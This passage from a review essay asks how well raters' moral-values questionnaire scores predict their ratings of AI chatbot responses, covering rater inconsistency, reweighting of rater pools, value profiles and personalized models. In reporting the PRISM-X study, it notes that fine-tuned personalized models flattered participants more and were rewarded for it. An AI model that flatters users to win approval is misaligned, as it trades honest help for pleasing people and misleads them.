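The value a text is meant to express is also a poor guide to the values of the people who identify with it. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write responses that reflected a particular value, and only nine of 80 correlated significantly with that value among raters. They also took 20 texts from each of two datasets whose creators had labelled the texts by value. The label matched the values of the people who identified with the text for only one text in one dataset and two in the other. Han and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the labellers' stereotypes, but the test was weak. Each text had 40 raters, and only 9 texts in one dataset and 11 in the other correlated significantly with any value. Chance alone would produce about 8 per dataset if the ten tests for each text were independent.

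None of these studies shows that different readings cause different ratings of AI outputs. Epstein and colleagues didn't ask whether the posts were good, safe or offensive. Two people can also agree on a rating for different reasons. A researcher could test this by asking raters both how offensive a response is and which values it attacks.

### Answers that change between sessions

Raters sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list and number of children. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details and the patients in a new order each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks, 6% to 20%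 of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison.

If these departures are random, two answers from one person to the same comparison would match about 89% of the time in the easiest case (0.94² + 0.06²) and 68% in the hardest (0.80² + 0.20²). OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when they compared chatbot responses. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but some of the apparent disagreement between raters of AI outputs may come from individual raters answering inconsistently. The 404 people may also be more consistent than most, because the other two-thirds of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks dropped out early.

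Some of this wavering is systematic. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients over time, perhaps because they saw more clearly what mattered or were just bored. Others changed their answers without any visible pattern. We can't tell from a person's choices alone whether she has reconsidered or stopped paying attention.

Fewer studies have asked people to rate the same AI outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten of the 87 participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. Choices of a "slightly better" response were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which people had found one response "much better". Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but close calls were also the least stable in the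 kidney study.

Unstable answers matter most when researchers predict single ratings or comparisons. This instability can't explain the small effect of care in D3CODE, because averaging a rater's scores over 35 comments cancels out most momentary noise.

### Separating the explanations

The clearest result comes from PRISM, where people's stated priorities predict which models they rate relatively highly. Had Chen and colleagues used only the text features, they would have found no average effect and might have concluded that people don't know what they want. A weak link between a survey and ratings can therefore come from poor measures of the rated items as well as of the people.

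It's less clear why other people's perceptions worked better than text features. Perceptions may match priorities because both are fairly abstract, but the perceptions were also averaged over many people, which makes them less noisy. The combination of 12 text features fell between the other two measures and did not differ significantly from either, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

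Chen and colleagues' results also show that some inconsistency is a response to the situation. For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as they did between people. Part of this variation was predictable, with length counting for more when the opening message was long and when the topic was controversial. A single score per person, whether for priorities or basic values, misses such shifts. Repeating identical items, as Keswani and colleagues did, removes differences in content but still can't distinguish a change of mind from carelessness.

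It is uncertain how far PRISM's results apply to basic values. Its questions were much closer to the task than any statement in the PVQ or MFQ-2, and their effects were still small, so a score for tradition is unlikely to better predict which everyday answer someone prefers. This is less certain for safety ratings, because a joke about a prayer directly touches on a moral concern, and people may have firmer views about it than about whether a recipe needs headings.

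One study could separate most of these explanations. Several hundred raters would answer the MFQ-2 or PVQ-RR on one day and, on another, judge pairs of AI responses that differ in a single respect, such as length or mockery of a religion. They would also say which values each response respects or attacks, and judge some of the pairs again a week later. If purity scores predicted ratings only among raters who saw something sacred under attack, differences in how raters interpret the responses would be part of the explanation. If the scores didn't predict ratings even among those raters, and repeated judgments were stable, the researchers could conclude that concern for purity has little to do with how people judge such responses.

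## Using values scores to choose raters and adapt models

A company that knows its raters' values can check whether those values resemble the public's and correct for any difference, or try to predict how each person will rate. If it knows its users' values, it can also adapt a chatbot's responses to them. Values are only weakly related to ratings, which limits how much the company can gain from these methods.

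### Reweighting a pool of raters

Suppose 100 raters judge the joke about a prayer. Half of the public scores above 3.3 on purity, but only 20 of the raters do. Survey researchers correct such an imbalance by post-stratification, which gives each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

| Purity score | Raters | Share of the public | Weight | Average rating of the joke |
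|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 50% | 0.625 | 2.0 |
| High | 20 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The unweighted average is 2.2 and the weighted one 2.5. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, weighting increases the 95% margin from ±0.20 to ±0.25, because 20 people now receive half the total weight. The weighted pool is as informative as 64 raters with equal weights. With five high-purity raters instead of 20, each would get a weight of 10, and the pool would be as informative as 19 equally weighted raters. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting samples, warns about this problem with small groups.

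Weighting by one score can also make the pool less representative on another. Suppose half of the public scores high on equality, as do 40 of the 80 low-purity raters but only four of the 20 high-purity ones. Before weighting, 44% of the pool scores high on equality. Weighting each purity group to half of the pool lowers this to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, further from the public's 50%. Correcting both scores at once requires four groups, and the four raters who score high on both might have to represent a quarter of the public. Splitting all six foundations this way would produce 64 groups, many of them empty. Survey researchers can avoid empty groups by raking, which matches the totals for each score separately, but the share of people with each combination of scores may still differ from the public's.

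Measurement error also weakens the correction. If the pool has too few people who care about purity, weighting by a purity score with a reliability of .82 removes only about 82% of the gap between the raters' actual concern for purity and the public's, assuming both follow bell curves with equal spread. Weighting by the PVQ-21's tradition score, which has a reliability of .40, would remove only about 40% of the gap in tradition, even if the weighted scores matched the public's perfectly.

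*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reweighting raters improves a model trained on their labels, using a simulation with 3,000 tweets. The simulated population had two equally common types of people, one stricter than average about offensive language and one more lenient. A balanced training set had six labels per tweet from each type, and a lopsided one had six from lenient raters and three from strict raters. The PAIR method counts each of the strict raters' labels in the lopsided set twice.

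Classifiers trained on the lopsided set were worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and copying the labels recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Yes-or-no classifications were about equally accurate with every training set, so a developer who checked only those wouldn't have noticed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying labels didn't help overall, though it helped somewhat on tweets people disagreed about.

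In the simulation, a person's type was the only systematic reason for disagreement, and Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristic is related to the labels. Values scores are only weakly related to them. In D3CODE, a one-point difference in care score was associated with a difference of 0.14 rating points, so correcting a pool whose average care score was half a point too low would raise its average rating by 0.07. A company could therefore give false reassurance by truthfully announcing that its raters match the public on care, while they differ from the public in whatever causes most of the disagreement.

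### Predicting a person's ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a language model instead of a questionnaire to infer people's values. The model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of what seems to matter to them. Ana's might mention that she objects to jokes about religious practice but doesn't mind curt replies. A second model uses the profile to predict her rating of a new item. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

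They measured its errors by log loss, which is higher when the model gave a low probability to the rating the person actually chose. The share of useful information that a profile keeps is

(loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with past ratings)

If the loss were 1.00 with no information, 0.93 with the profile and 0.90 with the past ratings themselves, the profile would keep 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%, of what the past ratings reveal about a person. On the four large datasets, which include the safety ratings in DICES-990, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70%. Past ratings may reveal little about a person, so this doesn't mean that profiles explain 70% of the differences between raters.

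Profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that had both, although the results for two of those four are noisy. The exception was OpinionQA, an American opinion survey whose demographics included people's politics, which predicted many of their answers. Using profiles and demographics together usually worked best.

It is less clear that the profiles describe values. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES-990 raters into just two groups, each with one shared profile, they kept 60% of the useful information. One profile mentioned a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm. This is close to a split between lenient and harsh raters. Ben could get the first profile because his ratings are low, even if he just reads the scale differently.

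A questionnaire score predicts ratings less well than a profile based on them, but it comes from different questions. A link between Ana's purity score and her ratings would therefore tell us something new, while a profile based on those ratings can only restate them. She can also fill in a questionnaire before she has rated anything. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people correct their profiles, which would be a sensible safeguard because a confident description of someone's values can do harm even when it's wrong.

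*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) takes a position between the two. It describes each rater by six weights, one per MFQ-2 foundation. The reward for a response is the sum of its values on the six foundations, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that foundation. These weights are not questionnaire scores. They can be negative, and a rater who scores high on care does not necessarily reward caring responses.

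Value profiles kept less information when *PluriHarms* tested them on judgments of AI harm. GPT-4.1 predicted 50 ratings by each person. Its average error was 26 points out of 100 with no information about the person, 23 with a value profile, and 20 with the person's other 100 ratings. The profile gave about 45% of the improvement that the 100 ratings did. The raters had also answered short versions of the Schwartz survey and the MFQ-1, but the paper doesn't test whether those scores predict ratings as well as a profile does.

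### The PRISM participants two years later

Better predictions are useful only if people notice the benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back to chat with four versions of Llama, a family of open-weight models, without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version, and the second received a written description of the participant. The researchers had fine-tuned the third on all participants' pooled PRISM ratings. They had also fine-tuned the fourth on PRISM, but it learned a separate set of numbers for each person from that person's own ratings.

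| Model | First choice after one response | Rating compared with the standard model (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the gain came from pooled preferences. Learning about the individual added only 1.5 points, although the difference is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues similarly found that personal information hardly improved predictions of PRISM choices.

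Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation than changing tastes. Participants both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and the two agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. Changing tastes are unlikely because 92% of participants said that the wishes they had written down in 2023 still applied. The PRISM pool was also diverse, so the pooled model may already have learned how to answer the kinds of questions each person tends to ask.

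The poor result for written descriptions is weaker evidence against personalization than it seems, because those models wrote shorter answers and people preferred longer ones. The models were also small, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models. None of the four models used a values questionnaire, so a PVQ profile might do better or worse.

Both fine-tuned models also flattered people more and behaved more like friends, and participants rewarded them for it. A company that trains on individual ratings may therefore learn how to please someone rather than what they value. Participants were much more comfortable with AI that learns from ratings and stated wishes than with AI that infers things about them, and they rated the use of psychological characteristics among the least acceptable methods.

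### Fitting advice to a user's values

Values seem more likely to matter when someone asks for advice than when they ask for a recipe. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, started with answers to the 57-statement PVQ from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They centred the scores and chose 152 profiles that differed widely, eight for each of the 19 values. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a person has won a six-month residency away from home, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on their help.

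Most of a person's 19 values have little to do with any one dilemma, so a language model first rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the person's centred score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. Ana's results for the residency dilemma might look like this, using invented scores.

| Value | Ana's centred score | Relevance | Product |
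|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring | +0.7 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Dependability | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Independent action | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Achievement | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Tradition is Ana's highest value, but the prompt omits it because the dilemma doesn't involve it. The prompt describes her as someone who strongly values caring and dependability and for whom independent action and achievement matter less. If a dilemma involved only values that Ana ranks below her average, all their products would be negative, and irrelevant values, with a product of zero, would rank highest unless the program excluded them.

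Besides this prompt, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried two ways of changing the model itself. Activation steering adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity while it writes. LoRA-DPO trains a small add-on for each value from pairs of responses, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each response expressed each value, and the researchers correlated the ranking of these scores with the user's own ranking of the values. GPT-4o rated how logical the advice was. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

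| What the model received | Match with the user's values (rank correlation) | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | .29 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | .37 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering | .34 | 3.5 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | .48 | 3.2 |
| LoRA-DPO | .38 | 3.7 |
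| LoRA-DPO and selected values in the prompt | .52 | 3.4 |

Demographics made practically no difference, and using a few relevant values worked better than using all 19. Two other models showed the same pattern, but all three are small by current standards, and a stronger model might pick out the relevant values from a full profile on its own. The best method also worked better for some people than for others, with a correlation of .61 for people whose top value was protecting nature and .41 for those who most valued dominance over others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' tendency to be cautious and helpful makes it harder for them to produce self-interested advice.

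A response counts as successful here if it expresses the user's values, but no users judged whether the advice suited them. In one check, 52 people rated the logic of responses and gave the best method 3.9, compared with 3.4 from GPT-4o. In another, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed certain values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, a difference that few readers would notice. The second check didn't include the methods that change the model itself.

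Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided asking users whether responses reflected their values because the answers would also depend on other qualities of the response. That is a good reason to measure separately which values a response expresses, but it doesn't settle whether users want responses that express their own values. Someone who values achievement may want a chatbot to remind her to consider her neighbours. PRISM participants rated reflecting their own values as the least important, on average, of the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues analysed.

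People may also rarely need such advice. In 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a clear conflict of values. They consider this a conservative estimate, since conflicts can emerge later in a conversation. Where the method works, a company could misuse it by appealing to Ana's values to sell her something. The profiles are sensitive data for the same reasons that raters' moral profiles are.

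### Auditing the texts instead of the people

Most preference datasets contain no values scores, so some researchers look for values in the texts themselves. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of seven broad values from philosophy and related fields. Five researchers used it to label 6,501 examples from a dataset that Anthropic had released for training chatbots. They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of that dataset and two others. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct.

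Among the hand-labelled examples, 37% expressed information seeking and 31% wisdom or knowledge. Only 6% expressed well-being and peace, and 3% justice and rights. A developer can use such figures to spot gaps, for instance when a chatbot is supposed to discuss human rights but its training data rarely mention them.

The figures don't show that the raters cared more about knowledge than about justice. A question about boiling eggs counts as information seeking no matter who judges the answers. Obi and colleagues also ran their classifier on both the responses that raters chose and those they rejected, so the totals for the Anthropic dataset would have been the same if every rater had made the opposite choices.

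Comparing the chosen and rejected responses in each pair would reveal more. If raters usually picked the response that expressed more concern for others, they would seem to reward that concern or something that goes with it, such as length. The result would still describe the choices of the whole pool, not the values of any one rater.

### Whose values should a pool reflect?

Suppose 10% of the public has a very strong concern for purity, and a joke offends only these people. In a pool of 100 raters that matches the public, 10 object. In a pool of 100 split evenly between people with and without this concern, 50 object. If a company takes the first 100 people who sign up, perhaps 2 object. The choice of pool can therefore determine whether anyone notices the problem, and researchers disagree about which to prefer.

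Eckman and colleagues recommend matching the rater pool to the population, which makes sense if a model is meant to reflect public opinion. But a majority vote in a matched pool would still ignore the ten people who object. A matched pool would also share the public's prejudices. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with more racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts, and few developers would recruit more of them to make a hate speech classifier representative. It's also unclear which population to match, since a model's users, the people it talks about and the citizens of its home country may all have different values.

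Others want a wider range of people than a random sample would supply. Saakyan and colleagues recommend diversifying rater pools by demographics and cultural zone so that developers don't miss content that only some groups find unsafe. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for balance in gender, politics, age and ethnicity. They trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved a model's emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved its toxicity results by 3.4 points.

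This shows that the make-up of a rater pool can affect the finished model, but Ali and colleagues compared demographic and political groups, not people with different values scores. They also found that keeping all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote did. A company that balances its pool and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of the benefit of balancing it.

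The case for ignoring raters' values is strongest when the raters, in Coyne's terms, extend the designers' judgment rather than speak for the public. Collecting moral profiles also puts raters' privacy at risk for what may be a small gain. The PRISM follow-up offers some support for this case, because people liked a model trained on everyone's preferences almost as much as one adapted to their own. But that pool of people was diverse, so the result doesn't justify hiring 100 raters who think alike.

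A company can choose a pool of raters that fits its purpose, although statistics can't determine who deserves a say. To estimate what the public thinks, it should recruit a pool that matches the public, starting with the characteristics that are more strongly linked to ratings than values scores are. To find harms that most people overlook, it should recruit extra people from the groups likely to notice them and keep every rating separate. If it wants raters to enforce a written policy, it should train them on the policy and has no good reason to ask about their moral views.
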